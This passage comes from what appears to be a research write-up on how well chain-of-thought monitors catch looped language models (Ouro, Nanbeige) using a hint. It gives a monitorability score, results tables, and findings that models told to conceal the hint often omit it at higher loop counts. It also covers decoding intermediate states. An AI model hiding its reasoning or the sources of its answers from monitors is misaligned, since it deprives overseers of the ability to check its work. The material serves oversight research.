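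The score compares how often this monitor spots the cue with how often the cue must have made the difference. If *a*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy with the cue, *a*<sub>0</sub> the accuracy without it, and *m* the share of correct answers that the monitor flags,

$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{m}{(a_1-a_0)/a_1},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the cue raises accuracy from 20% to 80%. At least three-quarters of the correct answers must then be due to the cue. If the monitor flags 45% of all correct answers, the score is 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

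They ran the two Thinking versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops. (With two loops, the models repeated themselves too often on the harder tasks.) The table shows the scores when the prompt also told the model not to reveal the cue.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 6 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 6 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 65.2% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 57.9% |
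| Science | 40.8% | 33.3% | 23.6% | 52.2% | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 47.6% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 50.8% | 43.1% |
| Health | 39.4% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| Average of all eight | 63.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 65.5% | 59.6% |

Without the instruction to conceal, the averages fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 71.9% for the larger one. Extra loops seem to matter mainly when a model is told to conceal something.

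Even then, the effect varies by model, task and number of loops. On the first three tasks, the larger model became slightly more monitorable at six loops and less monitorable only at eight. On health questions, the smaller model became much more monitorable. The samples are also small. The smaller model's logic scores are consistent with 66 to 68 correct answers at each loop count, with up to four from the same question. Still, a fall from 77.9% to 41.8% is probably too large to be chance.

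Wang and colleagues checked whether the change in monitorability between four and eight loops had a simpler explanation, such as a change in accuracy or in the length of the text. Across 32 combinations of model, task and instruction, the change in monitorability did not correlate significantly with either.

In the paper's examples, the model with four loops worked openly towards the user's guess. With six, it presented the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight, it often didn't mention the guess. The omission matters on the logic task because the deeper model mostly couldn't solve the problems itself. Without the guess, the larger model's accuracy fell from 22% at four loops to 14% at eight. With the guess and the instruction to conceal it, accuracy rose from 71% to 79%, so most of those correct answers must have come from the guess.

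This experiment is limited because Ouro was trained with exactly four loops. Running it with six or eight loops takes it outside its training, so the change may come from the unfamiliar loop count and not from any extra hidden reasoning. A model trained at all these loop counts would be a better test.

The second part of the study compares Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth.

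| Model | Layers run per token | Average score | Average when told to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | 44 | 81.4% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47 | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 73.4% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 66.1% | 69.4% |

The looped model came first in one column and second in the other, so looping doesn't automatically make a model harder to monitor. These models differ in training data and much else, though, and the differences may matter more than the loop. (Several models scored higher when told to conceal the cue, perhaps because thinking about the instruction made them mention it.)

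The study's results are consistent with the argument about equal depth, because two passes did no visible harm, while doubling the depth of one model did some harm on some tasks. The results don't establish what happened in Astra, a far more capable model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work linking greater capability to lower monitorability, which supports Korbak's explanation. They also cite posts by Neel Nanda and Rohan Subramani, who found that Astra can solve complex problems without a chain of thought. This finding is relevant to Greenblatt's second question, but both explanations would predict it.

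### Reading the state between loops

If a model reasons between tokens, a developer can try to read its state after each pass. This is easier in looped models than in ordinary ones because every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final loop. Olszowiec and colleagues therefore used each model's own output layers to decode every loop of their eight models.

The decoded states are readable but not very informative. In most of the models, the first loop usually settled which token the model would write. In Ouro, Parcae and the looped OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the token was settled, and mostly raised that token's probability. Huginn's top token changed more often, about 1.5 times per token on average. Other researchers who decoded Huginn's states found that the readings swung back and forth, depended on which layer was decoded,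 and showed no clear hidden chain of thought.

Decoding a state gives the word the model would write next, not the reason for it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the top token carries at most

$$\log_2 50{,}000\approx 15.6\ \text{bits}$$

while a state of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 32,768. The full list of probabilities says more than the top token, but it still describes only the next word. In Ouro-1.4B, attention to the part of a prompt that contained the answer rose 16-fold within two loops, a change that a list of decoded tokens wouldn't reveal. Trained probes can recover more, as they did when they detected harmful requests that Ouro went on to fulfil, but someone has to decide beforehand what the probe should look for.

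Other interpretability tools may partly work on looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, the parallel comparisons within a layer, kept much the same roles from loop to loop, so researchers may not have to reinterpret each head on every pass. A method that traces how a state affects later output broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked for only about two passes in Huginn. Sheffield and colleagues don't expect such tools to replace readable chains of thought soon, and they expect models that do a lot of hidden sequential reasoning to be even harder to interpret.
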